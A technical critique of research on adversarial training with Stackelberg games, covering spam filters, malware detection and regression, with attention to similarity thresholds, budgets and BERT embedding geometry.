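For the constrained model, Benfield and colleagues tested budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 messages on TREC, with the similarity threshold fixed at 0.999. They trained from 100 starting points at each budget and compared the results with those of the ordinary classifier in eight test years. They measured deviation as the Euclidean norm of the differences in P4, which is the square root of the sum of the squared yearly differences. The typical yearly difference in the table is this deviation divided by √8.

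| Budget m | Share of loss terms under the sum | Weight of one modified message under the averages (static message = 1) | Deviation from baseline | Typical yearly difference in P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1,999 | 0.0068 | 0.0024 |
| 2 | 0.10% | 999 | 0.0147 | 0.0052 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 399 | 0.0211 | 0.0075 |
| 10 | 0.50% | 199 | 0.0214 | 0.0076 |

These budgets are hard to compare with those of 2024 without knowing which loss the program used. If it used the sum, even 10 messages would have less weight than the smallest amount in the 2024 sweep, which was about 1.5% of the training set if 600 of the emails were spam, so all four budgets might be too small. If it used the averages, even one message would have 50% of the weight, far more than the largest amount in 2024.

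The deviations fit the averages somewhat better than the sum. Under the sum, ten modified messages should have roughly ten times the effect of one, because they supply so few of the terms. That would give a deviation of about 0.068. The actual deviation is 0.0214, about three times that for a single message, and nearly all of the increase comes before m = 5. Some levelling off is expected under the averages, because each further message adds less that is new. But the early stopping rule could have the same effect by ending the search before the weights get far from their starting values, which are those of the ordinary classifier.

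Benfield and colleagues found a fairly similar spread in results between starting points at all four budgets. This does not settle whether the effects of the modified messages are averaged or added together, because averaging over more messages should reduce the spread, while adding more effects together should increase it.

All of these effects are small. If 30% of the mail is spam and a filter correctly classifies 90% of spam and 90% of legitimate mail, raising its P4 by 0.0076 requires about 7 more correct decisions per thousand messages. No single difference can be larger than the norm, so at m = 10 the typical classifier's P4 was never more than 0.0214 away from the baseline's in any year.

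The setting with m = 2 and a threshold of 0.999 appears in two experiments, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The deviation is 0.0147 in the sweep over budgets and 0.0137 in the sweep over thresholds. This difference of 0.0010 is three times the difference between m = 5 and m = 10, so there is no good evidence that 10 messages had more influence than 5. The increase from 1 message to 5 is 0.0143, which is too large to dismiss as noise.

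Deviation measures the size of the influence but not whether it improves performance. A classifier that gains 0.01 in each of two years has a deviation of 0.014, and so does one that gains 0.01 in the first year and loses 0.01 in the second. Only the scores for each year show whether there was a benefit, and they are mixed. Of the four budgets, 10 gave the best results in 2001 and 2006 but did worse in 2002 and 2003. Benfield and colleagues think the classifiers may have been too pessimistic in those two years and conclude that the learner has to strike a balance between too little influence and too much.

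That explanation fits the order of the years badly. If spam moved steadily away from the training data, a classifier too pessimistic for the spam of 2002 should also have been too pessimistic for the spam of 2001. The collection's invented dates make any such trend doubtful, and the effects are so small that chance could have produced the same ups and downs. P4 does not break down the errors by type, which would help because an overly pessimistic filter of this kind should mainly block more legitimate mail.

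Some of the influence may come from the weighting rather than from simulated evasion. A threshold of 0.999 allows a message vector to turn by only about 2.6 degrees, so its direction barely changes, although its length may. Under the averages, the learner then gives very large weight to a few nearly unaltered messages. The obvious control is to give the same messages the same weight without altering them. Benfield and colleagues instead compare their classifiers with one that gives no message extra weight, so the deviation combines the effects of the weighting and the adversary's changes.

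### Few or many samples in malware detection

Experimental results on malware also conflict about the number of samples. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) describes an earlier study in which adding more than 100 adversarial examples during training made a neural network more vulnerable. This loss of resistance to attack differs from the usual harm of over-pessimism. In the 2019 paper's own experiments, adversarial training made the network much more robust, so 100 is not a general limit. A count also means little without the size of the training set and the weight of each example.

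In favourable cases, adversarial training can work with very few modified samples. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on detecting new malware campaigns, tests adversarial training on MalConv, a neural network that detects malware. The original network recognised 1 of 10 test samples from the Vflooder malware family. After training with five adversarial samples made by a single attack method, it recognised all ten. For another family, Mira, training with two samples made by a different method was enough for the network to recognise every test sample it had previously missed.

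The paper presents these two families as extreme cases to show how unpredictable the method is, and ten test samples are few. Still, the cases show that a small number of adversarial samples can have a strong effect. *Phantomware* attributes the success of only two or five adversarial samples to how much they differed from the original malware. The learner also cannot always choose how many to use. None of the 11 attack methods in the paper produced an adversarial sample for every malware family, and for some families a method produced only a few.

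## The similarity threshold for modified data

Benfield and colleagues illustrate the need for a similarity threshold by comparing a readable rewording of a scam email with a string of meaningless letters.

| Altered version | Similarity to original | Angle from original | Adversary's loss | Spam probability | Thresholds that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rewording | 0.992 | 7.3° | 0.869 | 0.58 | 0.9 and 0.99 |
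| Meaningless letters | 0.735 | 42.7° | 0.443 | 0.36 | none of those tested |

The spam probabilities follow from the losses as p = 1 − e^(−loss). The adversary seeks only a low loss, so without a threshold it chooses the meaningless letters. They are also the only version that gets past a cut-off of 0.5, so the threshold excludes the attack that works and permits one that fails. The example therefore supports the threshold less clearly than Benfield and colleagues intend. A failed attack can still be useful in training, because any message whose classification is uncertain affects the learner's weights.

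The simulated adversary can also produce data less realistic than random letters, because it chooses 512 numbers directly and they need not correspond to any text. The quickest way to lower a message's score is to move it in the direction opposite to the weights w, which is the same direction for every message. Without a threshold, an advertisement for watches and a bank-transfer scam would move towards the same point, and the learner would train on data that no longer resembled either.

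A threshold of 0.9 or 0.99 separates the two versions as intended, but 0.999 forbids both. Benfield and colleagues used 0.999 when they varied the budget and when they compared their model with the unconstrained one. If the similarities in the example come from the same kind of BERT vectors as those in the experiments, the adversary in those experiments could not have made the article's own example of a realistic change. One email is not enough to determine the right threshold, but it suggests that 0.999 is too strict.

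### Thresholds as angles

Each threshold sets the largest angle by which the adversary may rotate a message vector. Thresholds of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 allow about 25.8, 8.1 and 2.6 degrees. Each step divides the angle by roughly 3.2, even though the thresholds get closer together. The widest gap in the tested range is almost 18 degrees, between 0.9 and 0.99, where no other thresholds were tested.

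If a message keeps its length, these turns move it by at most 45%, 14% and 4.5% of that length, according to the formula √(2(1 − δ)). This formula relates δ to the perturbation radius ε, which limits distance directly.

Whether such a turn is enough to change the classifier's verdict depends on where the message starts. The boundary between the two verdicts, where the score w·x is zero, is flat, passes through the origin and is perpendicular to w. Let φ be the angle between the original spam message X⁰ and this boundary. The adversary does best by turning the message straight towards the boundary, and can get it across only if φ is smaller than the permitted angle. In terms of the vectors, that means

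w·X⁰ / (‖w‖ ‖X⁰‖) < √(1 − δ²),

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The left side is the cosine of the angle between the message and the weights, and the right side is 0.436, 0.141 or 0.045 for the three thresholds.

In 512 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about 0.044 in absolute value. So even at a similarity threshold of 0.999, the adversary can flip a message whose vector aligns with the weights no more closely than a random vector often would. This gives only a sense of scale, because trained weights are not random and BERT vectors are not evenly spread.

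The classifier's confidence is a poor guide to a message's angle from the boundary, because a classifier with a long weight vector w can be confident about messages that a small rotation would move across it. A spam probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score of 2.2. If the lengths of w and X⁰ multiply to 20, the message is 6.3 degrees from the boundary, and the adversary can flip it at similarity thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 but not at 0.999. If they multiply to 5, the same probability puts the message 26.1 degrees away, just out of reach even at 0.9, the loosest of the three thresholds.

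### Three thresholds with two modified messages

Benfield and colleagues varied the threshold on the TREC emails, keeping the budget at two messages and training from 100 starting points at each threshold value. As in their budget test, they measured how far the median P4 scores were from the ordinary classifier's over the eight test years.

| Threshold δ | Largest turn | Deviation from baseline | Typical yearly difference in P4 |
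|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.0203 | 0.0072 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.0196 | 0.0069 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.0137 | 0.0048 |

The deviation is larger when the adversary has more freedom, but most of the increase occurs between δ = 0.999 and δ = 0.99. The deviations at δ = 0.99 and δ = 0.9 differ by only 0.0007, less than the 0.0010 difference between the two results at m = 2 and δ = 0.999, so these figures do not show that δ = 0.9 had more influence than δ = 0.99.

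Median performance was consistently lowest at 0.9, where results also varied more between starting points. Benfield and colleagues conclude that an adversary with this much freedom produces data too unrealistic to represent what real adversaries do. This is plausible, since the 25.8-degree turn allowed at 0.9 is more than three times the turn in their readable rewording. However, the effect on performance was small. The deviations show that no year's median at 0.9 was more than 0.0203 from the baseline. The deviations at 0.9 and 0.99 were also almost the same, so either the two thresholds performed almost equally or 0.99 had larger gains in some years and smaller losses in others.

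Lowering the threshold δ from 0.999 to 0.9 increases the permitted angle tenfold but the deviation by only about half, so the adversary's movement may not be the main source of the deviation. Much of it could come from the extra weight that averaged losses would give the two messages at every threshold. Setting δ = 1 would not isolate that effect, because it fixes a message's direction but not its length.

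The result also belongs to one budget. With less weight on the modified messages, 0.9 might have done no worse than the others.

### Consistency across starting points

The threshold had a clearer effect on reliability. Benfield and colleagues compared the constrained model, with m = 2 and δ = 0.999, with their unconstrained 2024 model. They trained each from 100 random starting points and plotted the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles for every test year. The constrained model was far more consistent. They treat this as a separate improvement from its gain in performance, which they describe as more modest.

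In their 2024 article, Benfield and colleagues said the model was sensitive to its starting point because the adversary was unrestricted, and they recommended trying many starting points. A learner who does this must then choose a good classifier before the data that would identify it have arrived. This problem mostly goes away if nearly every starting point gives about the same classifier.

But a very tight constraint would produce a narrow spread whether or not the simulated messages were realistic. At 0.999 the direction of each message hardly changes, so the runs differ mainly in which two real messages the adversary received. A method that ignored the adversary and always returned the ordinary classifier would be perfectly consistent. The greater spread at 0.9 fits this reading, and it means that some of the consistency at 0.999 comes from how little the adversary can change the messages.

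The two models also differ in ways besides the constraint, and any of these could affect the spread. The 2024 adversary generates new messages, while the 2025 adversary edits real ones. The older generator's values lie between 0 and 1, but the numbers in a BERT vector can be negative, so the older model cannot run on BERT vectors without adaptation. A cleaner test would compare the 2025 model with the same model at δ = −1, which permits every direction and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

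### No limit on length

The earlier analysis of the game showed that the adversary usually has no best reply, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. The same formulas, combined with the permitted angles, also give the new form of the learner's problem.

The earlier message has a spam probability of 0.9 and vector lengths that multiply to 20. Suppose the adversary turns its vector as far towards the boundary, or past it, as the threshold allows, and then changes the vector's length.

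| Threshold δ | Spam probability at a tenth of the original length | At the original length | At ten times the original length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.79 | practically 1 |

The adversary gains by stretching the message at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, where it can cross the boundary, and by shrinking it at 0.999, where it cannot. Adding an intercept (a constant that the adversary cannot change) to the classifier would not help, because stretching and shrinking would still lower the rest of the score.

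The losses do have limits that the adversary can approach. For a modified spam message that can cross the boundary, the adversary's loss approaches 0 and the learner's grows without bound. For one that cannot, both losses approach log 2, or 0.69, whatever the weights are. If the learner plans for these limits in place of the missing best reply, the modified messages no longer influence the weights through their losses. They only rule out weights that would let any of them cross. The game then reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the static data with one extra requirement:

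w·X_i⁰ ≥ √(1 − δ²) ‖w‖ ‖X_i⁰‖ for every modified spam message i.

Each spam message the adversary controls must start at least as far from the boundary as the adversary is allowed to turn it. This follows from the formulas in the 2025 article, although the article does not state it.

Unlike the problem in the experiments, the reduced problem is convex, so its best solution does not depend on where a search begins. The choice between summed and averaged losses also makes no difference, because the modified messages contribute only a constant. If the ordinary classifier already leaves enough room around the adversary's messages, the learner should keep it, apart from the slight effect of removing those messages from the static data. At δ = 0.999, enough room means only 2.6 degrees around two messages. Measuring these angles for the ordinary classifier would show how much of the observed deviation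 the exact game can explain.

The reduction also gives an extreme picture of over-pessimism. If δ is zero or lower, the adversary can carry any message to the boundary or beyond. For negative thresholds the only weights that meet the learner's need for a finite loss are all zero, and the resulting classifier gives every message a spam probability of one half. (The displayed requirement applies only to positive thresholds.)

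Benfield and colleagues exclude modified messages whose vectors have zero length, because cosine similarity is undefined for them. They argue that a reasonable classifier would treat empty data as suspicious and that, with a suitable threshold, an empty message would not count as similar to the original. Neither argument covers a message whose vector is very short but not zero. Shrinking a vector to a thousandth of its length leaves its similarity to the original unchanged, and the classifier then gives it a probability close to one half, which does not indicate suspicion. The model also sets no limit on how far a vector can be stretched.

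The ban on zero length also affects the equations. In the learner's condition ∇_w F = 0, each modified message influences the weights, and at an exact solution the length of its vector determines how strongly. A message that is already far enough from the boundary should have no influence, so its vector would need zero length. The equations therefore have no exact solution if the best weights leave even one modified message farther from the boundary than necessary.

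In such cases, the algorithm's result depends on how it searches. The modified messages start at their original lengths, and the number and size of the steps limit how much longer or shorter they can get, so the early stopping rule helps determine the adversary's strength. A different solver, or the same one allowed to run longer, could return a different classifier at the same m and δ.

If each modified message had to keep its original length, the adversary's best reply would be to turn it as far as the threshold allows, directly towards the boundary and past it if possible. The message's lowest score would then be

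‖w‖ ‖X⁰‖ sin(φ − arccos δ),

unless the message already points so nearly opposite to w that a smaller turn gives the lowest possible score. Since this reply is also the one that costs the learner most, the learner would be minimising the largest of many convex losses. That problem is convex as well, and standard methods can solve it without the system of 1,541 unknowns. The choice of messages would still affect the result, but the solver's starting point would not.

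### Cosine similarity as a measure of meaning

Even with the length fixed, the threshold keeps messages realistic only if texts with a small angle between their vectors have much the same meaning. Benfield and colleagues rely on BERT for this, but the evidence that BERT meets this condition without further training is poor.

Researchers usually test such a measure on pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity. They compute a rank correlation, which is 1 if cosine similarity puts the pairs in the same order as the ratings and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reports an average correlation of 0.55 when a sentence's vector is the average of BERT's vectors for its words and word pieces, and 0.29 when it is the vector of the special marker that BERT places at the start of each text. Both did worse than averaging vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives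 each word the same vector in every context.

Further training on sentence similarity makes an encoder's similarity scores match ratings much more closely. On a standard set of rated pairs, *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) reports correlations of 0.20 for BERT's start marker, 0.47 for its averaged vectors and 0.85 for SBERT, the version of BERT that *Sentence-BERT* introduced for comparing sentences. The same threshold could therefore preserve meaning reasonably well with one encoder and poorly with another.

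BERT's vectors point in a narrow range of directions, which is part of the problem. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 encoders on seven collections of sentence pairs and found that random pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.549 in BERT-base, the standard smaller version of BERT. A score of 0.735 for a string of meaningless letters therefore does not mean that three quarters of the message survived. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), which studies word vectors, corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity of random pairs. Subtracting Parupudi's figure as a rough baseline leaves 0.19 for the meaningless letters and 0.44 for the rewording, out of a possible 0.45.

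These figures cannot simply replace the originals, because BERT-base vectors have 768 numbers and the 2025 experiments used 512, so the encoder or its output was different. But they do show that the meaning of a threshold depends on the encoder. The average similarity of random pairs was 0.954 in RoBERTa, a retrained relative of BERT, and 0.996 in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. With GPT-2 vectors, a typical unrelated sentence would pass a threshold of 0.99. In one small encoder trained for comparing sentences, the average was 0.018, so a threshold of 0.9 would be very strict. A learner should look at the similarities of random pairs and of real rewordings before choosing δ.

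A few dominant dimensions cause much of the crowding. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that removing five of them made the vectors of several language models much more evenly spread. Parupudi similarly removed the ten directions along which the vectors varied most from the nine most crowded encoders, including BERT-base. The average correlation between cosine similarity and the sentence pairs' labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Well-spread encoders averaged 0.60 with nothing removed, so choosing one of those would help more.

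Parupudi's comparison also weakens the case for using cosine similarity when it leaves length unrestricted. Euclidean (straight-line) distance tracked meaning almost as well, trailing by 0.006 on the crowded encoders and 0.0002 on the others, and a limit on it would stop the adversary from stretching a message indefinitely. Benfield and colleagues suggest that Brückner and Scheffer's older model performed poorly on the Amazon reviews because it measures movement by Euclidean distance, but the two measures appear too similar in Parupudi's comparison for that to explain much.

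Some changes of meaning are hard to detect with any of these encoders. PAWS, one of Parupudi's collections, contains sentence pairs made by scrambling words, so two sentences can share most of their words but differ in meaning. The correlation on PAWS was 0.14 for crowded encoders and only 0.24 for well-spread ones. The well-spread encoders reached 0.59 on pairs of Quora questions, which also have yes-or-no labels. A high cosine similarity may therefore mean that a rewritten message has kept its vocabulary, even if its offer or instructions no longer make sense.

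*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) gives a related reason to doubt that cosine similarity tracks a message's content. Nastase and Merlo represented each sentence in several ways using models of the BERT family and tested what linguistic information each representation held. In Electra, the average of the token vectors was almost at right angles to the vector for the start marker, yet the two did about equally well on tests of grammar and meaning. In RoBERTa, the two were close together but performed very differently. Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions that cosine similarity does not capture. This does not test the adversary's constraint directly, because they compared different representations of the same sentence, while the constraint compares an original and an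 altered message within one representation. But if a weighted combination of dimensions encodes some part of a message's content, a small change in the vector's direction can change that content for the same reason that it can change a spam verdict.

This evidence covers the full range of similarity, from unrelated sentences to close paraphrases, so a good correlation would not show whether 0.99 or 0.999 is the better limit. It also concerns only vectors of real sentences. The simulated adversary searches the permitted angle for the vector that lowers the score most, and that may be a vector no text produces. To check, the learner could find real messages whose vectors are close to the modified ones and ask people whether those messages still do what the spammer wants.

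## Both settings in a regression problem

Benfield and colleagues varied one setting at a time in their classification experiments. Their paper *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* varies both together, for a model that predicts a number instead of a class.

### A target instead of a verdict

In the example, a surveyor values houses with a prediction model. Two houses are identical except that one is 1 km from the nearest station and the other is 4 km away. The model predicts £500,000 for the nearer house and less for the farther one, so the owner of the farther house has a reason to understate the distance. Claiming to be next door to the station would raise the valuation most, but the surveyor would notice. A smaller lie might go unnoticed, and the similarity threshold is meant to limit the simulated adversary to lies of that size.

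The prediction is w·x, with no constant added. If y is the true value, the learner's loss is (w·x − y)². The adversary has a target z, equal to y plus some increase ν, and its loss is (w·x − z)². Suppose the farther house is worth £410,000 and its owner wants £451,000. If the model predicts £440,000, the learner's loss is 30² = 900 and the adversary's is 11² = 121, with prices in thousands of pounds. Unlike a spammer, who always gains from a lower score, this adversary can overshoot its target. A prediction of £470,000 would raise its loss to 361.

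The rest of the bilevel model, including the cosine constraint, is the same as in classification. The learner uses the averaged loss, which gives the modified group half of the total weight.

### The data and the simulated attacks

The first data set has 11 measurements, such as acidity and alcohol content, and a quality score for each of 4,898 wines. The imagined adversary is a producer who misreports the measurements or bribes the assessors. Benfield and colleagues call the wines red, but *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes a set of 4,898 wines as white, and the red set in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) has 1,599 wines. The second data set has six features and the sale price for each of 414 houses.

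Benfield and colleagues scaled all features and labels to between 0 and 1, trained on 80% of the items and tested on the rest. They altered a tenth of the test items, about 98 wines and 8 houses. The target for each was its true label plus two standard deviations of the test labels, which can exceed the top of the scale for the best wines. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* has a more believable producer, who wants every wine to score at least 6 (or 8, in a severe version) and does not alter wines that already reach that score.

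To simulate adversaries of differing ability, Benfield and colleagues drew each altered item's similarity threshold at random between 0.8 and 1. They then computed the best attack on an initial predictor, w^init, which they don't define but is probably the ordinary regression. Every predictor in the comparison, defended or not, therefore faced attacks designed for the same undefended predictor.

This departs from the intended game, in which the adversary sees the learner's final weights before responding. It also favours the defended predictor, because the false data in the test were designed to fool the earlier predictor, and an attack tailored to one set of weights will often work less well on another. Homeowners who had learned how the defended predictor works might deceive it more successfully.

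### The error curves

Benfield and colleagues plotted the mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and true label, for budgets up to about 50. On both data sets, they report that the error is high at very low budgets, falls to a minimum, then rises again and levels off at roughly the error of ordinary regression. The best threshold was 0.95 on both. The best budget was m = 1 for the wines and m = 2 for the houses, where budgets of 13 to 23 did about as well. They conclude, as they did for classification, that the adversary can have too little influence or too much.

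The curves are weak evidence for a single smooth optimum. For the wines, the error at the best threshold is lowest at the smallest possible budget, so there is no lower budget at which it could have been high. For the houses, the error is low in two regions, and a learner who searched only above m = 10 would have chosen a quite different budget.

The differences are also small. The vertical axis for the houses seems to run only from 0.015 to 0.0175. With 83 test houses, mispricing one house by 46% of the price range would account for that whole span. Benfield and colleagues describe only one split into training and test data, and they chose the best settings by test error, so some of those settings' advantage is probably luck.

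The plateau is also odd, because a learner who greatly overestimates the adversary should do worse than ordinary regression, yet the error at high budgets only returns to about the same level. The weighting could explain this without any adversary. At m = 1, one wine counts as much as the other 3,917 training wines combined. Even if the algorithm left that wine unaltered, the predictor would shift towards fitting it, and whether this helped would depend on the wine. As m grows, the modified group becomes representative of the training data, and the fit gradually returns to ordinary regression. The error would then be erratic at low budgets and flat near the baseline at high ones, which is close to what Benfield and colleagues found.

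The threshold of 0.95 lets the adversary turn an item's vector by about 18 degrees. Three quarters of the test adversaries would have drawn a looser threshold. If matching the typical adversary worked best, the best threshold should have been nearer 0.9.

### Hitting the target by scaling

The threshold may not have had its intended effect for a more basic reason. Suppose the surveyor's model adds £5,000 for each square metre of floor area and subtracts £30,000 for each kilometre from the station. Both houses have 106 square metres, and the model predicts £500,000 for the nearer one and £410,000 for the farther one. The owner of the farther house could report any of the following.

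| Report | Floor area | Distance | Valuation | Cosine similarity to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 106 m² | 4 km | £410,000 | 1 |
| Everything multiplied by 1.1 | 116.6 m² | 4.4 km | £451,000 | 1 |
| A shorter distance | 106 m² | 2.63 km | £451,000 | 0.9999 |
| Next door to the station | 106 m² | 0 km | £530,000 | 0.9993 |

The second report hits the target exactly, and by cosine similarity it is no change, even though it moves the house farther from the station. The last row is the absurd lie that the threshold should exclude, but in these units it passes even a threshold of 0.999, because the floor area is a much larger number than the distance. Scaling the features to between 0 and 1, as Benfield and colleagues did, can fix the problem in the last row, but not the one in the second. If the scaled floor area were 0.5 and the scaled distance 0.4, claiming a distance of 0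 would give a similarity of 0.78, which is below a threshold of 0.95.

In general, let p = w·X⁰ be the prediction for the original item. If p and z are both positive, the adversary can multiply every feature by z/p. The prediction becomes z, the adversary's loss is zero, and the similarity is 1, so the attack is allowed at any threshold. The learner's loss on that item is then (z − y)² = ν², whatever the weights are. The modified items contribute a constant, and the learner is left to minimise

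(1/n) Σ (w·D_i − γ_i)²,

which is ordinary regression on the static data. Neither δ nor the adversary's target affects the answer, and m matters only because the adversary's items are missing from the static data. (The gradient that Benfield and colleagues list in their appendix includes a penalty on large weights that their stated objective lacks. If the program used it, the answer is ordinary regression with that penalty, which still does not depend on δ.)

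The argument holds only if nothing limits the vector's length or the individual features, and if the target isn't zero. In *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* the target is zero, because a rival wants every wine to score 0. If the predictor had a constant b, z − b and w·X⁰ would also need the same sign, and they often wouldn't have it for items valued below b.

The prediction for the original item must also be positive. Otherwise the adversary has to turn the vector until the prediction changes sign, and a strict threshold may prevent that. The adversary can then only shrink the vector, which moves the prediction towards zero and the learner's loss towards y². For an item with a low true value, y² can be smaller than ν², so in principle the learner could lower its loss by giving that item a negative prediction. The reduction to ordinary regression is therefore certain only among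 weights that give all the adversary's items positive predictions. With labels between 0 and 1, a sensible predictor's weights should nearly always meet this condition.

### What the algorithm solves instead

If the exact problem ignores δ, why did the results vary with it? The likely answer is that the equations describe something other than the exact problem. Taking the dot product of each condition on the modified data with the item X_i removes the constraint terms, as it did in classification. Now let p be the prediction for the modified item. The adversary's condition leaves

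(p − z)p = 0,

so p is either z or 0. The pessimistic condition leaves

(p − y)p = λ(p − z)p.

With p = z, this becomes (z − y)z = 0, which is false for any positive target above the true value. That leaves p = 0, so the equations can hold exactly only if the model predicts a value of zero for every modified house, the opposite of what the house's owner wants.

This doesn't contradict the theorem behind the equations, because one of the theorem's assumptions fails. In their classification article, Benfield and colleagues assume a property called calmness. Here it means roughly that the distance from a near-best reply to a best reply is at most a fixed multiple of the difference in their losses. This can fail with squared losses. If the weight vector has length 1, a reply that misses the target by 0.01 is 0.01 away from a best reply but has a loss of only 0.0001, so the distance is 100 times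 the loss. At a miss of 0.001 the ratio is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the miss shrinks.

The algorithm thus searches for a solution that does not exist for sensible weights, and returns the weights it has when it stops. The threshold can influence that search because it appears in the equations. The appendices of both articles also give the derivative of the constraint with the wrong sign, and if the program has the same error, the threshold affects the search incorrectly. The advantage of the 0.95 threshold may be real for this algorithm with these stopping rules, but it is not evidence that an adversary limited to 18 degrees resembles a real one.

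A limit on distance would give the threshold's job to something that scaling can't evade. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, study a regression game in which the adversary pays a penalty γ times the squared distance it moves an item. Its best reply changes the prediction from w·x to

(αz + w·x)/(1 + α), where α = ‖w‖²/γ.

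If an item has a prediction of 0.4 and a target of 0.7, the adversary moves the prediction halfway to the target, to 0.55, when the squared length of w equals γ. When the squared length is a quarter of γ, the adversary moves it only to 0.46. The learner's loss on the modified items still depends on the weights, and smaller weights make the adversary less effective. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the prediction approaches the target and the learner's loss approaches the same constant as under the cosine limit.

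### Scaling in the test data

The test attacks use the same cosine constraint, so scaling affects them too. If the initial prediction is positive, an adversary with a threshold of 0.99 can hit its target as exactly as one with a threshold of 0.8. The random thresholds therefore do not produce the intended range of abilities.

If w^init is the ordinary regression, its error on every altered item is exactly two standard deviations of the test labels. The altered tenth therefore adds 0.4s² to its mean squared error, where s² is the variance of the test labels. A predictor that ignored the features and gave every item the average test label would have a mean squared error of s² over the whole test set, and no attack could change that error. It would beat ordinary regression on this test whenever the features explain less than a third of the variance in the labels of the unaltered items. Some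 of the benefit of adversarial training could therefore come from relying less on the features.

The benefit also depends on which attack the test program chose, since many attacks can hit the target exactly. Suppose the ordinary regression predicts 0.4 for a house and the target is 0.7. Multiplying every feature by 1.75 hits the target, but it also raises any other predictor's valuation by 75%, so a defended predictor that gave the original house 0.4 would also predict 0.7. Changing only the distance to the station could hit the same target and do much less harm to a predictor that gave distance less weight. Benfield and colleagues do not specify how they chose between these attacks.

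### Which features the adversary moved

The model works directly on measurements, so Benfield and colleagues could examine how the simulated adversary changed each feature. They averaged the absolute change in each one and interpreted a small average as a sign of vulnerability, because a slight adjustment had apparently been enough to fool the predictor. In the wine data, residual sugar changed most, followed by pH and sulphur dioxide, and chlorides changed little. In the housing data, distance to the nearest station changed most, while the transaction date and longitude seemed easiest to exploit.

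A small change in a feature does not necessarily mean that the feature is vulnerable. If the adversary scales the whole item, each feature changes in proportion to its original value, so the ranking reflects which features have large values. If the adversary instead takes the shortest route to its target, each feature changes in proportion to its weight in the predictor. In that case, a feature that barely changes also barely affects the prediction, and the adversary would gain very little by misreporting it.

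The size of the movements is also hard to interpret. The axes run to about 500 for the wines and 25 for the houses, although all features supposedly lie between 0 and 1. If the movements are in those scaled units, the adversary stretched some items far beyond anything in the data, which the cosine constraint permits. If they are in the original units, comparing a change in pH with a change in grams of sugar does not show which is easier to exploit. The ranking also differs in another version of the article, where Benfield and colleagues report that alcohol moved most and single out citric acid as the vulnerable feature.

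## Costs and feature limits as other restraints on the adversary

The similarity threshold replaced an older restraint, a cost that grows as the adversary moves its data. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, put such a cost into the pessimistic game that Benfield and colleagues later built on. ### A quadratic penalty on movement

The follower in this game stands for everyone who sends mail, legitimate senders as well as spammers, and it may alter every message in the training set. There are no static data, so the budget is always at its maximum and only the cost holds the follower back. In the version with logistic loss, the follower replaces each original message x⁰ with the x that minimises

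log(1 + e^(w·x)) + (ρ/2)‖x − x⁰‖².

The first term is small when the filter gives the message a low spam score. The second charges for the squared distance from the original, and a higher penalty weight ρ means less freedom. The best reply is

x = x⁰ − (σ/ρ)w,

where σ is the spam probability of the altered message. The follower moves each message directly against the weights by a distance of σ‖w‖/ρ. This can't exceed ‖w‖/ρ, and it is small for messages that the filter would let through anyway.

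With the penalty, the follower has only one best reply, because exactly one message with a given score is closest to the original. The loss is also convex and the squared distance strictly convex, so their sum has a single minimum.

The proof assumes that every vector of features corresponds to some possible message. Brückner and Scheffer recorded each email as ones and zeros showing which words it contains, but a reply computed by the formula will usually include fractions, which match no real email. Benfield and colleagues dropped this assumption in their 2024 model, along with the assumptions of convexity and a unique reply.

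Brückner and Scheffer also counted the words that the follower added and deleted. At ρ = 4, it made about 32 changes to the average spam message and 3 to the average legitimate one. At ρ = 1,024, these averages fell to below 2 and practically zero. They attribute the difference between spam and legitimate mail to the fact that legitimate senders and recipients want the same thing. The difference also follows more mechanically from the formula, because legitimate messages start with a low σ and so hardly move.

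### The case against zero-sum models

In a zero-sum version of this game, the follower tries to maximise the learner's loss. It would push legitimate mail towards the spam side to get it blocked, which no legitimate sender wants. It would also treat spam differently. Suppose, for example, that the weights have length 1, so that a message's score is its distance from the boundary, and that the filter catches messages with positive scores. With ρ = 0.5, a penalised adversary can move a message by at most 2, the same as an adversary with a hard limit of 2.

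| Original score of the spam message | Score under a hard limit of 2 | Score under the penalty, adversary wants delivery | Score under the penalty, zero-sum adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (firmly caught) | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.90 |
| 1 (caught) | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −1 (already delivered) | −3.00 | −1.40 | −2.90 |

The zero-sum adversary puts most of its effort into messages that have already got through, because the learner's loss keeps growing as the mistake gets worse. A spammer gains nothing from this extra loss. Under the hard limit, both adversaries would move every spam message the full distance. This is why giving the adversary a separate objective matters in Brückner and Scheffer's game but made so little difference in the constrained one.

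Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four collections of dated email. They trained each filter on samples of 400 messages from the oldest 4,000 and tested it on 20 successive batches of later mail, which gives 80 comparisons for each pair of filters. The version whose adversary wants its mail delivered did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and worse in 5. The zero-sum version did better than logistic regression in 29 and was never worse. The delivery version did better than the zero-sum version in 48 comparisons and worse in 9.

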